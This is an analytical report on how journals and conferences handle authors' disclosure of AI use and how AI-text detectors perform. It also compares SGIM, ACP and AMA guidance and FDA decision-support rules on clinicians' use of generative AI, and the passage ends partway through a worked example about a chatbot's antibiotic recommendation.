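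Authors declared AI use in 4.1 percent of *JAMA Network Open* submissions, the highest rate of any JAMA Network journal, yet Wolfrath and colleagues found that only 0.2 percent of its published articles acknowledged LLM help with writing. Part of the gap comes from their method, because they included articles from before the journals began asking about AI use, counted only help with writing, and searched for a fixed list of model names. Manuscripts with disclosures also fared worse with editors, according to Awesome Capital's report, so fewer of them were published. Still, the difference is twentyfold, so it is plausible that some declarations made at submission never appear in the published article. In radiology, medical students and a faculty member at the University of Alabama at Birmingham found disclosures in 1.7 percent of nearly 2,000 papers, according to UAB (2025).

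Opinion pieces had the highest rates of both declared and detected AI use. Letters and Viewpoints were more likely than original research to include a declaration of AI use, and the detector flagged 6.7 percent of invited commentaries, compared with 2.2 percent of original investigations. The JAMA Network's August 2026 ban on drafting opinion articles with AI covers these formats.

### Two conferences where disclosure is common

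Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, which review full papers as journals do. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, counted AI disclosures at two of them. EMNLP, a conference on language processing, accepted 3,216 papers in 2025, and 1,290 of them (40 percent) disclosed AI use. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, received 19,525 submissions for 2026, and 12,577 of them (64 percent) disclosed it. Mohapatra and Pruthi used an LLM to find the disclosures, and it agreed with human readers on all 100 papers in a sample.

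| Source | Papers | How the authors disclosed | Share disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | 75,172 published papers, all sciences, from 2023 | In the text, as each journal required, if it did | 0.1% |
| Wolfrath and colleagues | 7,251 published articles, *JAMA Network Open*, 2022–2025 | In the acknowledgments; writing help only | 0.2% |
| UAB | Nearly 2,000 radiology papers | In the paper | 1.7% |
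| Perlis and colleagues | 82,829 submissions, JAMA Network, 2023–2025 | Answer to a question at submission | 2.7% |
| AlFayyad and colleagues | 25,114 submissions, BMJ Group, 2024 | Answer to a mandatory question at submission | 5.7% |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | 3,216 accepted papers, EMNLP 2025 | In the text or an author checklist | 40% |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | 19,525 submissions, ICLR 2026 | In a separate section of the manuscript | 64% |

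The two lowest rates come from searches of published papers and cover years when few authors used LLMs. Timing can't explain the top of the table, though, because JAMA Network authors were disclosing AI use at a rate of about 6 percent in October 2025, around when ICLR was collecting its submissions.

Computer scientists do use LLMs more. Liang and colleagues estimated that by September 2024, LLMs had altered 22.5 percent of sentences in computer science abstracts, against 8.9 percent in a group of *Nature*-branded journals. That is about two and a half times as many, but the disclosure rates at ICLR and the JAMA Network differ more than tenfold. Most of the gap in disclosure must therefore come from how readily users disclose, which probably depends on both the field's norms and how they are asked.

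ICLR's rules told authors to disclose any LLM use, and the conference wanted the disclosure in a section of the manuscript itself, where authors could see one another's statements and copy the habit. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* (r02b) describes an update warning that the conference might reject papers with extensive, careless and undisclosed use. The update came after reviews were already circulating, so it cannot have prompted the statements, but authors already knew that the conference cared about disclosure.

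On a medical submission form, one person answers the question about AI use for the whole team. BMJ Group manuscripts had almost nine authors on average, and each additional author lowered the odds of disclosure by about 1 percent, even though a larger team ought to be more likely to include someone who used a chatbot. One likely reason is that the submitting author often doesn't know whether the coauthors used one. Making the question mandatory doesn't ensure an accurate answer if the submitting author never asked them.

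High disclosure rates don't guarantee informative statements. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions with no authors in common. The authors wrote in general terms that AI had helped polish the language but had no role in the research, and they accepted responsibility. Mohapatra and Pruthi suspect that authors write such statements to satisfy the policy.

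### What readers want to know

Mohapatra and Pruthi also asked 109 computer science researchers how necessary it is to disclose AI use in 21 research tasks, on a scale from 1 (no need) to 5 (always). The average rating was 2.95. Generating synthetic data sets scored 4.02, proposing hypotheses 3.54, translating a paper 3.31, writing or editing code 2.96, and finding relevant literature 2.46. Editing a paper to make it more readable also scored below 2.5, in the range labeled "rarely" necessary. Ratings rose by about half a point when the AI did most of the work with loose supervision, and fell by nearly as much when a person closely supervised it.

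Authors disclosed almost the reverse. Of ICLR's statements, 96.5 percent mentioned editing, 16.1 percent code, 2.1 percent synthetic data and 1.6 percent translation, and EMNLP's were similar. Most respondents (71 percent) wanted authors to accept responsibility explicitly, but 23 percent of ICLR statements and 2 percent of EMNLP statements did. Medical authors also mostly disclose language help, which made up two thirds of declared uses in the JAMA Network letter.

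This mismatch is weaker evidence than it looks. Few authors generate synthetic data with an LLM and nearly all edit text, so a low count of disclosures for synthetic data may reflect rare use. Nobody knows how many authors used AI for each task, so we cannot tell which uses they hide. The 109 respondents were also volunteers from a field unusually comfortable with AI, and the researchers recruited them through their own networks. Fewer than half wanted to know which model the authors had used. A medical editor would probably care more, since the JAMA Network requires the version and the dates.

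Mohapatra and Pruthi recommend that venues list which tasks authors must disclose, which they should, and which they may leave out. They would make disclosure optional when AI is used for editing, whereas the ICMJE's rules make no exception for editing. Such a list would need regular revision as models take on more of the research. Of the 65 leading computer science conferences, 35 have a disclosure policy, and 29 of those borrow closely from four professional societies, which have a poor record of revising their own policies. Each society has changed its policy between one and four times since early 2023, mostly in minor ways such as moving text or adding rules for reviewers. None specifies what details a disclosure must contain.

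### Why authors stay silent

The most innocent explanation for nondisclosure is that authors are confused about what to disclose. According to *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA Network Journal Submissions*, JAMA Network researchers replying to a reader's letter in *JAMA* suggested that authors may disagree about which AI use they should disclose. *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, an obstetrician's opinion paper (Matsubara, 2026), attributes the confusion to the blurred line many journals draw between editing, which authors must disclose, and grammar checks, which they need not.

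In a survey of 777 researchers by Yusuf and colleagues (2025), which Mohapatra and Pruthi summarize, the likely reasons for not disclosing AI use included researchers' own judgment that the use was appropriate and a sense that using AI had become normal. Few people acknowledge a spellchecker, and a researcher who thinks of a chatbot the same way will not acknowledge it either. This view will probably become more common as AI use spreads.

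Authors' fear of the consequences of disclosure is harder to fix by rewording a policy. Matsubara describes authors who worry that reviewers will score a polished manuscript lower if it comes with an AI disclosure. The same authors may worry that if they submit strong data in awkward English, editors will wonder why they did not use AI. RheumNow also lists fear of biased editorial review among the reasons authors do not disclose. Disclosing AI translation also reveals to reviewers that the authors are not native English speakers. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest that venues hide disclosures of language help from reviewers until the review is over.

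Experiments on readers suggest that authors' fear of disclosing AI use is partly justified. He and Bu cite Schilke and Reimann, who concluded that disclosure erodes trust, and Reif, Larrick and Soll, who found that people judge those who use AI more harshly. Mohapatra and Pruthi describe an experiment on research abstracts by Akpinar and colleagues (2026) that had more mixed results. Readers rated abstracts labeled as human-written and LLM-edited highest for clarity, and those labeled as entirely LLM-written lowest for quality and trust. They also speculated about the origin of unlabeled abstracts, and labels removed those suspicions.

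If medical reviewers react in the same way, disclosing AI use carries little risk for an author who used it to fix the English but considerable risk for one who had it write the paper. Most disclosures would then describe editing and leave out the uses readers most want to know about, which roughly matches the counts. Nobody has yet tested this on editors deciding about real manuscripts.

Editorial data don't settle whether disclosing AI use hurts a manuscript's chances. At JAMA Network journals, disclosure was more common among manuscripts that editors rejected or authors withdrew before review. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, by Evanko and Di Natale, found a much higher rate of rejection before review for manuscripts with AI-generated text at the journals of the American Association for Cancer Research, but it identified that text with a detector,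 not through disclosures. These patterns may arise because weaker papers rely on AI more often. But an author who sees only the JAMA Network figures could reasonably conclude that disclosure does not help.

He and Bu describe the reluctance to disclose as caution. Alex Glynn, who works on research literacy at the University of Louisville, rejects that description in Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* and compares the omission to hiding a conflict of interest: "I would describe it as a lie." This seems right for an author who knew the rule and broke it, but too harsh for one who had a chatbot smooth a paragraph under a policy that exempts "light editing." Glynn would have publishers drop such exemptions, so that authors would have to disclose light editing too.

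The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* and its sister journal now require an explicit AI disclosure statement in every manuscript they publish, and say there should be no "penalty" for using AI (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors*). When no statement is required, a missing one can mean that authors used no AI, forgot to disclose it, or hid it, whereas the new rule means that authors who hide their use have to make a false statement. But explicit questions do not always get accurate answers. Most authors who had registered their trials late gave *The BMJ* a wrong answer about registration, even though anyone could look up the date. A preprint of the BMJ Group's AI study, *Authors self-disclosed use of artificial intelligence in research submissions*, concluded that the group's mandatory questions "may have only limited value" and that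 journals need other ways to detect undisclosed use.

### What detectors can prove

An AI-text detector scores how closely a passage resembles LLM writing. Evanko and Di Natale provide the best evidence on false alarms in medical research. They ran a detector on manuscripts from before ChatGPT, when almost any flag must be an error, and it flagged 40 of 18,467 abstracts (0.22 percent). In 2024 it flagged 2,749 of 11,959 (23 percent). At the earlier error rate, only about 26 of those flags would be false, so a flag on an abstract at these journals is very likely correct.

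False flags are a greater concern with other detectors and at other journals. *JAMA Network Open* had a flag rate of 11.3 percent in March 2025, and the detector's highest monthly rate before ChatGPT was 2.2 percent. If false flags occurred at that rate, one flag in five would fall on an author who had not used AI. False-flag rates are also estimated from text that researchers wrote before they had read years of LLM prose, and nobody knows whether they still hold for people whose own style has drifted toward it. Earlier work by Liang and others found that detectors wrongly flag people who write in a second language more often, and many medical researchers write in one.

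Detectors also miss much AI use. The detector that Wolfrath and colleagues used flagged only six of the 15 articles that disclosed LLM help, perhaps because the help was slight. *AI and the research assistant* (2026), a study of economics working papers, found that a detector flagged about one in seven papers that disclosed AI use, and that about one in eight flagged papers disclosed it. Its detector looked at introductions, which do not show AI help with coding or data cleaning.

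Even a correct flag from an AI detector does not prove a violation. Evanko and Di Natale's tool could not separate text that an LLM wrote from text that it translated or edited, and several publishers treat these uses differently. *An analysis of AI generated content*, which used the detector Pangram on workshop papers, notes that Pangram measures writing style and cannot tell whether authors used AI in other parts of the research. Disclosure can protect authors if a detector later flags their paper because, as Mohapatra and Pruthi point out, a statement made in advance is evidence of what they did.

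Evanko and Di Natale also recorded what happened when a journal changed its rules on a known date, which He and Bu could not do. Late in 2023 the cancer journals banned reviewers from using generative AI, with no visible penalty for breaking the ban. The number of reviews the detector flagged fell from 46 to 34 in that quarter but began rising again within a few months, and in 2024 the detector flagged 4.8 percent of reviews.

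### Rejections and retractions

The clearest enforcement figures come from outside medicine. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, used an AI detector to screen submissions to its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting results. The organizers first ran several analyses to check that the detector would not produce many false positives. In *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track*, they announced that they would reject 178 submissions, 18.4 percent of the total, without review. They would also reject another 123 unless the authors provided evidence of substantial human engagement. This second procedure was fairer because authors could respond with drafts and notes before a final decision.

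The JAMA Network has banned AI drafting of opinion articles, which resemble position papers. An editor there who wanted to enforce the ban would have to choose, as the NeurIPS organizers did, between acting on a score and asking the author for proof.

Fabricated references are much easier to act on, because an editor can check whether a cited paper exists. In May 2026 the preprint server arXiv began banning scientists for a year if their work contains hallucinated references or other obviously AI-generated content, according to Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026). The penalty is heavier than any in the medical journals' disclosure policies, and it depends on evidence that the author cannot easily dispute. It does not affect authors who check every reference but don't disclose that they used AI.

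Retractions tend to follow equally crude evidence. The Elsevier journal *Surfaces and Interfaces* published a paper whose introduction opened with a chatbot's reply to the author's request. The editors, reviewers and authors had all let the sentence through. The journal later retracted the paper for suspected undisclosed AI use and for duplicated text and images (*We must set the rules for AI use in scientific writing*, Times Higher Education). Because the paper had other faults, the case doesn't show that a journal would retract an otherwise sound paper over a missing disclosure.

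The medical studies do not report how many manuscripts editors rejected, corrected or retracted because the authors had concealed AI use. The JAMA Network and BMJ Group papers count only what authors declared, although EASE advises journals to report regularly on how well authors follow their policies. Roy Perlis, who led the JAMA Network study and edits the network's AI section, told MedPage Today that editors "simply have to trust authors to be honest." An author deciding whether to disclose chatbot use can read about a possible disadvantage of doing so, but will struggle to find a medical researcher who was penalized for not disclosing it.

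## What medical societies tell clinicians

Journals' rules stop at the manuscript. Physicians who use generative AI in caring for patients get professional guidance mainly from medical societies.

According to RheumNow's *ACP Position Statements on the Ethics of AI in Medical Practice* (2026), the American College of Physicians (ACP) noted that organizations worldwide had published 200 sets of AI ethics guidelines and 17 consensus statements, but that physicians still lacked practical advice for a visit with a particular patient. Three American bodies have written statements broad enough to compare: the Society of General Internal Medicine (SGIM), which represents general internists; the ACP, which has 163,000 members across internal medicine and its subspecialties; and the American Medical Association (AMA), which brings together more than 190 state and specialty societies.

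### How the societies wrote their statements

A 21-person writing group worked with five of SGIM's committees on the society's statement, *Recommendations for Clinicians, Technologists, and Healthcare Organizations* (Crowe, Shah and colleagues, 2024). SGIM's Council approved the text in April 2024, and it appeared online that November and in a journal issue in February 2025. The group chose its topics by consensus and does not describe a systematic literature search or any grading of the evidence.

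The statement cites mixed evidence. Several studies, including one by two of the statement's authors, had found that LLMs did well on difficult diagnostic cases. In a pilot that also involved members of the group, AI drafted replies to patients' messages, and physicians felt less burdened but saved no time. The references also include two *Forbes* columns and a company's press release about an AI prescribing assistant.

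The ACP has published two papers. Daneshvar, Pandita and colleagues wrote the first, *Artificial Intelligence in the Provision of Health Care* (2024), for the college's medical informatics and ethics committees. They reviewed laws, ethical principles and empirical studies, and the Board of Regents approved the paper in February 2024. Its ten recommendations were meant to inform policy on all AI, but the paper called it "too early to comment" on the full implications of generative AI. The ACP's summary describes the paper as being about predictive AI, which estimates things such as a patient's risk of sepsis.

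ACP (2026) announced the second paper, on ethics, on August 31, 2026. ACP's ethics committee based it on a narrative review, in which authors select and discuss the literature without a fixed protocol. Outside experts commented on it, and the Regents approved it in April, according to epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026), a synopsis by a clinical reference company.

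The AMA makes policy by a vote of its House of Delegates, which consists of physicians, residents and medical students from every state and medical field (AMA). Its Board approved AI principles in November 2023, but the delegates could not agree on AI at their next annual meeting and postponed the matter until November 2024, as MDedge's *AMA Wrestles With AI But Acts on Prior Authorization, Other Concerns* reported. Some objected that hospitals would have to disclose every algorithm they used, and that telling patients about AI could damage patients' trust in their physicians.

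The AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*, the report behind the policy, addressed these objections by limiting disclosure to AI that directly affects medical decisions. The delegates adopted the policy on November 12, 2024. The report's fiscal note estimated the cost at less than $500, which is consistent with its main purpose of setting out positions for the AMA's lobbyists and educators to argue for.

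In June 2026 the AMA's delegates added policies on decision support, AI-written notes, insurers and autonomous AI. They had a report, *AMA's Framework to Convey Evidence-Based Medicine in AI Tools* (2026), that they had ordered from the science council a year earlier. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) reports that the council considered AI's long-term effect on patient outcomes undetermined.

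The societies' advice reflects what delegates will vote for or what a few experts think after reading, and neither process tests whether the advice protects patients. The societies are also less independent of one another than they appear. Matthew DeCamp, a physician and ethicist, cowrote the SGIM statement and both ACP papers, and two of his SGIM coauthors sat on the ACP committees behind the 2024 paper. Agreement between SGIM and the ACP therefore counts for less than agreement between independent groups would.

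### What each society asks for

| | SGIM | ACP | AMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician oversight | Physicians keep the final decision, but developers should not count on them to catch errors | AI informs a physician's independent judgment and never replaces it | A licensed physician who could do the task unaided must be able to intervene |
| Telling patients | No instruction to do so | Lean toward telling them, including about note-taking software | Tell them when AI affects a decision or deals with them directly |
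| Privacy | Discusses the problem without a recommendation | Remove identities from data used to build models; pass a federal privacy law | Use generative AI only under a practice policy and in line with privacy law |
| Validation before use | Clinicians appraise AI as they would a new treatment; developers pay for trials | Test in varied real clinics and publish peer-reviewed research | Developers disclose their validation evidence to buyers |
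| Autonomous AI | Needs evaluation standards that did not yet exist in 2024 | Rare, low-risk, and with a clinician within reach | Only at the treating physician's direction, with auditable safety data |

The societies give different advice about ambient scribes, which are software that listens to a visit and drafts the note. The ACP's 2026 paper says disclosure should start with the scribe, and that physicians should tell the patient that it is running and how it handles the recording. In general, the college recommends "erring on the side of disclosure" but leaves the details to the physician's judgment, according to Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026). Under the AMA's policy, the physician should record the scribe's use in the chart because it affects the medical record. But the AMA defines disclosure as covering AI that bears on decisions and treatment, so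 a physician could follow its policy without telling the patient about the scribe.

The AMA's rule for AI that affects decisions is also unclear because it calls for disclosure "to both physicians and/or patients." A hospital that told only its physicians could claim to have complied.

The ACP's 2024 paper relies on a December 2019 survey to support the view that patients want to know when AI is used in their care. Of 926 respondents, 95.7 percent thought it important to be told if AI had played a big role in their diagnosis or treatment, and 86.5 percent if it had played a small one. The survey predates ChatGPT by three years. It also asked only whether being told was important, which is easy to agree with, and not whether patients would give up part of a short appointment to hear about it. The AMA cites a February 2023 Pew poll in which 60 percent of Americans said they would be uncomfortable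 if their clinician relied on AI. That discomfort can be a reason to tell patients, but it also explains why some delegates feared doing so.

The AMA and the ACP disagree about how to protect patient privacy. The ACP wants developers to strip identities from patient data and pool it before training a model, though it concedes that this is hard with free text. The AMA considers this method outdated, since modern computing can often match stripped records to people again, and it wants developers to build privacy into medical tools from the start. It also warns that users have few ways to control what happens to information they type into a chatbot. It therefore tells physicians that generative AI should comply with the law, for example through a business associate agreement, a contract in which a vendor that handles patient data accepts duties under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. SGIM's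 statement has no comparable instruction and contains no warning against pasting a patient's history into a public chatbot.

The AMA is the most specific on validation. Its policy lists eleven kinds of information that developers should disclose, including regulatory status, the sources of the training data, validation in the intended patients and how the developer maintains the algorithm. It says physicians should use generative AI only when they have "adequate information regarding the product." Read strictly, this would rule out most general-purpose chatbots, because their developers keep much of this information secret, but "adequate" is vague enough that physicians could use them anyway. The June 2026 policy commits the AMA to work with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards for evidence in decision support, which implies that those standards don't exist yet.

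All three societies are cautious about AI that acts without a clinician, but SGIM is the least restrictive. Crowe and colleagues, writing for SGIM, describe automated decisions as a large potential benefit and consider that AI might one day handle some chronic and preventive care entirely. The ACP would keep autonomous AI rare and confine it to simple, low-risk decisions. The AMA's delegates voted in June 2026 to seek laws that would put such tools under the treating physician's direction, and its chief executive, John Whyte, then wrote an op-ed about a Utah pilot of autonomous prescribing. In October the AMA issued a separate governance framework for agentic AI, which carries out multistep tasks on its own (Gleeson 2026, *American Medical Association rolls out governance framework for agentic AI solutions*).

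### Advice for particular specialties

Radiologists have used AI for longer than most physicians, and under closer regulation. Daneshvar and colleagues report that 531 of the 694 AI devices the FDA had authorized by October 2023 were for radiology. Most of these analyze one kind of image for one purpose, unlike a chatbot, which takes questions on any subject. The AMA bases its summary of the American College of Radiology's position on a 2019 joint statement by European and North American radiology societies. According to that summary, a model should be visible and understandable to outsiders, including patients, and patients should know when AI is their main point of contact. The joint statement gives European and American radiologists the same standard, but it was written for an earlier technology. An LLM can give a fluent explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer, so a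 clear explanation is not enough to make the model understandable.

In colon capsule endoscopy, a patient swallows a small camera and software helps search the video. *Expected Values of Artificial Intelligence in Colon Capsule Endoscopy*, a position statement from a consortium on AI in capsule endoscopy, pairs each task for AI with a performance measure. The risks it lists under ethics include overreliance and deskilling, the loss of skills that clinicians no longer practice. But its measure for ethics is awareness of the issues and guidelines, which a clinic could claim without changing anything. The consortium also admits there is "very little literature" on ethics in its field.

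Mental health care poses a different risk, because the patient may talk to the chatbot alone. *The Digital Mirror* is a review by researchers, not a society's statement, but its advice is more specific than most society guidance. It recommends that clinicians screen patients before offering a generative AI tool, and exclude or closely monitor those who are suicidal or have psychotic conditions. It also recommends limiting the tool to a set period and a set goal, such as practicing a skill between sessions, and having the organization name the clinical supervisor responsible. A hospital could check each of these steps from its own records.

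The UK's General Medical Council is a regulator, not a society, and can remove doctors from practice. On generative AI, it tells doctors to use their "professional judgement to apply the principles in our guidance," according to *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*. The AMA gives much more detailed instructions, although it cannot discipline a physician for ignoring its AI policy.

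### What a clinician could do tomorrow

Most of the sentences in these statements describe attitudes. SGIM tells clinicians to "remain attentive to developments in generative AI," and the ACP's 2026 paper tells physicians and trainees to "recommit to the competencies of caring." Nobody could show that a physician had failed to do either. A smaller number of instructions name an action:

- Use generative AI only where the practice has a policy on it and the vendor has accepted its legal duties over patient data (AMA).
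- Tell patients when a scribe is running and what happens to the recording (ACP).
- Give "consent and final review" before AI-generated notes or messages go out in a physician's name (AMA).
- When AI directly affects a patient's care, see that its use is "documented in the medical record" (AMA).
- Don't base a decision on generative AI "unless confident that you can justify" it to patients and peers (SGIM).

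The instruction about the chart is the easiest to check because following it, like registering a trial, leaves a dated record that a hospital, an insurer or a court could examine later. Physicians can comply with the other items without leaving a record. SGIM's test also depends on the physician's own confidence, which a persuasive chatbot may raise. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians’ interactions with AI* points out that LLMs tend to word their recommendations as definite, whatever the underlying uncertainty, and may answer the same question differently the next time.

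SGIM makes 32 recommendations, of which nine address clinicians, twelve developers and eleven health care organizations. Only one of the nine tells clinicians what not to do. This balance fits SGIM's view that safety depends more on how developers build a tool than on how carefully a physician uses it. But developers are not members of SGIM, and the society cannot make them follow its recommendations.

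Even the AMA's more practical advice can be weak where following it would take up members' time. Its June 2026 policy on AI-written notes says that training before use is "highly recommended" but does not specify how long the training should last, who should provide it, or what a physician should be able to do afterward.

### Who should catch the errors

Most AI policies assume that a clinician will check the output, and this assumption is the subject of the sharpest disagreement. The abstract of SGIM's *Recommendations for Clinicians, Technologists, and Healthcare Organizations* calls for a "major frameshift" among developers, away from expecting clinicians to "supervise" generative AI.

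Crowe and colleagues doubt that physicians will notice when a tool performs badly. LLMs can invent facts or leave them out, and omissions are especially hard to catch. A physician who reads an AI summary of a patient's record can look up a suspicious statement, but to notice that the summary lacks a drug allergy, the physician would have to read the record, which is the work the summary was meant to save. Crowe and colleagues also object that technologists have assigned physicians the job of "AI supervisor" without asking whether they want it. They add that companies have financial reasons to bring products to market early. A company has less reason to prevent errors if physicians will take responsibility for them.

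They compare the tool they want to a pilot's GPS, whose accuracy the pilot shouldn't need to question when planning a flight. The comparison is weaker than it seems because the right treatment, unlike a plane's position, often depends on what the patient wants. Certified aviation receivers also check their signals and warn the pilot when the position is unreliable. LLMs have no equally dependable warning, so a physician who stopped questioning one would be trusting it more blindly than a pilot trusts GPS.

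The ACP and the AMA keep the physician's judgment at the center because AI can give bad advice when its data are flawed or incomplete, and because the physician has examined the patient. The ACP's 2026 paper adds that AI cannot be accountable to patients or come to know their values over time. Journals also cite accountability when they refuse to list AI as an author. The AMA's policy requires set points at which a qualified human can intervene, and these must come earlier in a patient's care when the possible harm is greater.

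However, some of the ACP's own evidence supports SGIM. Daneshvar and colleagues cite research on automated systems in which experts relied on them too much as often as beginners did, and training made little difference. If that holds for LLMs, the additional training the college recommends will not make physicians reliable checkers. Its 2026 warning against deskilling will not be enough either. Physicians need their skills to catch errors, but they may not use them when a plausible answer is already on the screen.

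The AMA has a similar problem with a case it uses against insurers. It cites ProPublica's reporting that Cigna used a tool to deny 300,000 claims in two months, with an average review of 1.2 seconds each. The AMA's remedy is to require review by a physician of the right specialty, but the case also shows that review offers little protection when the reviewer has no time to think. A physician who approves fifty AI-drafted messages between appointments faces a milder form of the same time pressure.

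The societies' positions are closer than their slogans suggest. All three leave the final decision to the physician, including SGIM, which wants physicians to keep "ultimate decision-making authority" and tells developers to make outputs easy to verify. The AMA also wants developers to carry more of the burden, mainly through liability. The societies differ on whether patient safety should depend on the physician's reading of the output.

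For now, a physician should carefully read an AI-drafted reply about a drug dose under any of the three statements. Their differences will matter more as tools improve. SGIM wants products accurate enough that physicians needn't question them, whereas the AMA requires final review of content written in a physician's name and sets no level of performance at which that review could end. SGIM is right that developers shouldn't treat physician review as a safety feature when it hasn't been proven to work. But the tool SGIM wants did not exist when it wrote its statement, and it gives clinicians little help with the tools they had. Neither society had trials showing whether physicians catch enough errors to justify the time they spend on review.

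### Do societies protect their members' role?

The medical societies that insist on physician oversight of AI collect dues from physicians, and critics who suspect self-interest can find support in the societies' texts. The AMA defines the "qualified human" who oversees AI as a licensed physician, and its *Who can be licensed as a physician?* states that AI cannot hold a physician's license. It also prefers the term "augmented intelligence," which implies that AI only assists. The ACP shares that preference when AI informs clinical decisions. In *Physicians are not providers* (2026), Snyder Sulmasy and Carney wrote for the same ACP ethics committee against calling physicians "providers," which the college thinks undermines their professional identity, according to Patient Care Online's *ACP Calls for End to “Provider” Terminology in Clinical Practice* (2026).

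SGIM is open to the same charge. Its complaint about physicians becoming "AI supervisors" concerns their working lives as well as patients' safety, and SGIM also urges hospitals not to replace staff with technology.

The AMA also asks more of others than of its members. In June 2026 it called for laws requiring insurers to audit their AI tools at least once a year, and again whenever the model changes materially. In its policies for physicians' own tools, it recommends training and promises standards. It wants physicians to keep control of decisions influenced by AI, but not to be liable for a tool's performance when they had no reason to know of a problem. It supports a ban on discrimination by algorithms, but strongly opposed a federal rule that made physicians responsible for "reasonable efforts" to find and reduce it.

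In *Will artificial intelligence undermine the profession of medicine?*, the physicians Wartman and Densen (2024) list self-interest, power, prestige and profit among the threats to professionalism. Experts interviewed for *Role-Differentiated AI Competencies and Curriculum Implications for Health Professions Education* said humans should keep making diagnoses, both because a license makes the physician responsible for any harm and because handing over that responsibility would give away part of the profession itself.

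The societies respond that the same arrangement benefits patients. The ACP's 2026 paper cites a duty that "puts patient care above self-interest," but stating a duty is no evidence that physicians fulfill it. The better reply is that physicians can lose their licenses or be sued, so a harmed patient has someone to hold accountable. The AMA's demands on insurers also protect patients, who lose care when a tool wrongly denies a claim. The AMA also has an argument for limiting physicians' liability, since developers know how they trained and tested a model and physicians usually don't. But this argument weakens the case for physician oversight, because a physician who can't judge a tool well enough to be liable for it is also poorly placed to supervise it.

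Some of the advice runs against members' interests. The ACP asks physicians to tell patients about AI even though patients may trust them less for it. SGIM suggests using AI to expand the scope of practice of other clinicians, such as nurse practitioners, who already compete with its members for primary care visits.

Self-interest therefore doesn't refute the oversight rule, but it is a reason not to accept the rule on the societies' word. The AMA's definition of a qualified human is the part hardest to explain by patient safety. It requires the training to "independently provide the same medical service without the aid of AI," which would be enough to ensure a competent check. But it also requires a physician's license, which excludes nurse practitioners, who in many states diagnose and prescribe without a physician's supervision. Under the AMA's policy, a nurse practitioner who has managed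 a patient's diabetes for years would not count as qualified to overrule an AI recommendation about that patient's insulin.

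## What the law requires and what it leaves to the profession

Medical societies cannot compel physicians to follow their advice on AI, but courts, licensing boards and regulators can give that advice legal weight. In the United States, the FDA regulates medical devices, including some software, while the states license physicians and their courts hear most malpractice suits. Neither system clearly covers much of what physicians do with chatbots.

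### When advice software is not a medical device

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a patient's care. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some of it from the legal definition of a medical device, so developers can sell it without FDA review. To qualify for this exclusion, the software must meet four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets with dozens of examples.

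| Criterion | What the software must do | Software that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Avoid analyzing medical images, signals from lab instruments, or patterns such as heart tracings | A program that looks for nodules on a CT scan |
| Medical information | Display, analyze or print information about a patient, or other medical information such as peer-reviewed studies and practice guidelines | A program that bases a diagnosis on information nobody can trace to accepted sources |
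| Recommendations | Support a health care professional's decision without replacing or directing the professional's judgment | An insulin calculator for patients |
| Independent review | Let the professional review the basis for the advice instead of relying mainly on it | A ranked list of depression drugs that doesn't identify the studies behind the ranking |

Software that fails any one of these criteria is a device, and its developer may need FDA clearance or approval before selling it. The "professional" can be anyone a state licenses, registers or certifies to provide care, including nurses and pharmacists. FDA therefore accepts a nurse practitioner as a reviewer of AI advice, although the AMA's policy would not.

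Developers usually decide for themselves whether their software meets the criteria and don't have to ask FDA first, so the exemption relies partly on trust.

### What FDA changed in January 2026

On January 6, 2026, FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on the four criteria. Marty Makary, then the commissioner, said the new version would "cut unnecessary regulation" and promote innovation in AI, although the text mentions AI only in passing.

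The main change concerns software that gives a single answer. Under the 2022 guidance such software was a device, so developers had to list alternatives even when only one option made clinical sense, as the law firm Covington points out. FDA still holds that a specific answer fails the recommendations criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency will now use enforcement discretion, meaning it does not intend to enforce device requirements that could apply.

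For developers, enforcement discretion has much the same effect as an exemption, but Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that FDA can withdraw it. Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) says such products could satisfy the criterion. That reading is too generous, because a product under enforcement discretion is still a device.

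FDA also relaxed its position on risk scores, which the 2022 guidance had treated as device functions. The agency now leaves alone a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it will regulate the same program if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger complain that it's unclear where the line falls between the two. FDA hasn't defined "clinically appropriate" either, so a developer relying on the new policy has to guess what its central term means.

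FDA has eased the disclosure needed for independent review. It still recommends that developers describe the software's data, methods and validation in plain language, but it now accepts a summary suited to the user and warns against overloading clinicians with information. Software for urgent decisions remains a device because a clinician would have no time to review its basis. FDA worries that clinicians would rely too heavily on the machine's suggestion, a tendency called automation bias.

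The agency made these changes without asking for public comment. Arnold & Porter thinks FDA's own rules would normally have required comment on changes this large, which leaves the guidance open to a court challenge. The firm also suggests that FDA may have skipped this step because it didn't consider the changes major. Gonzalez and Newberger agree that FDA used to be too strict with low-risk software, but they worry that unvalidated risk scores could harm patients.

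### A typed question and an uploaded scan

Suppose a company sells an LLM chatbot to hospital doctors. A doctor tells it that a patient with pneumonia was in the hospital last month and is allergic to penicillin, and asks which antibiotic to use.

A typed question meets the inputs criterion, as would a single lab result. The answer meets the medical information criterion if it draws on guidelines, drug labels and published studies, but this is harder to show for a model that learned from the open web. A list of suitable antibiotics meets the recommendations criterion. Naming a single antibiotic may qualify for enforcement discretion, and FDA's examples include software that recommends a specific one. But the policy applies only when a single option is appropriate, and a chatbot may name one drug when three would be suitable.

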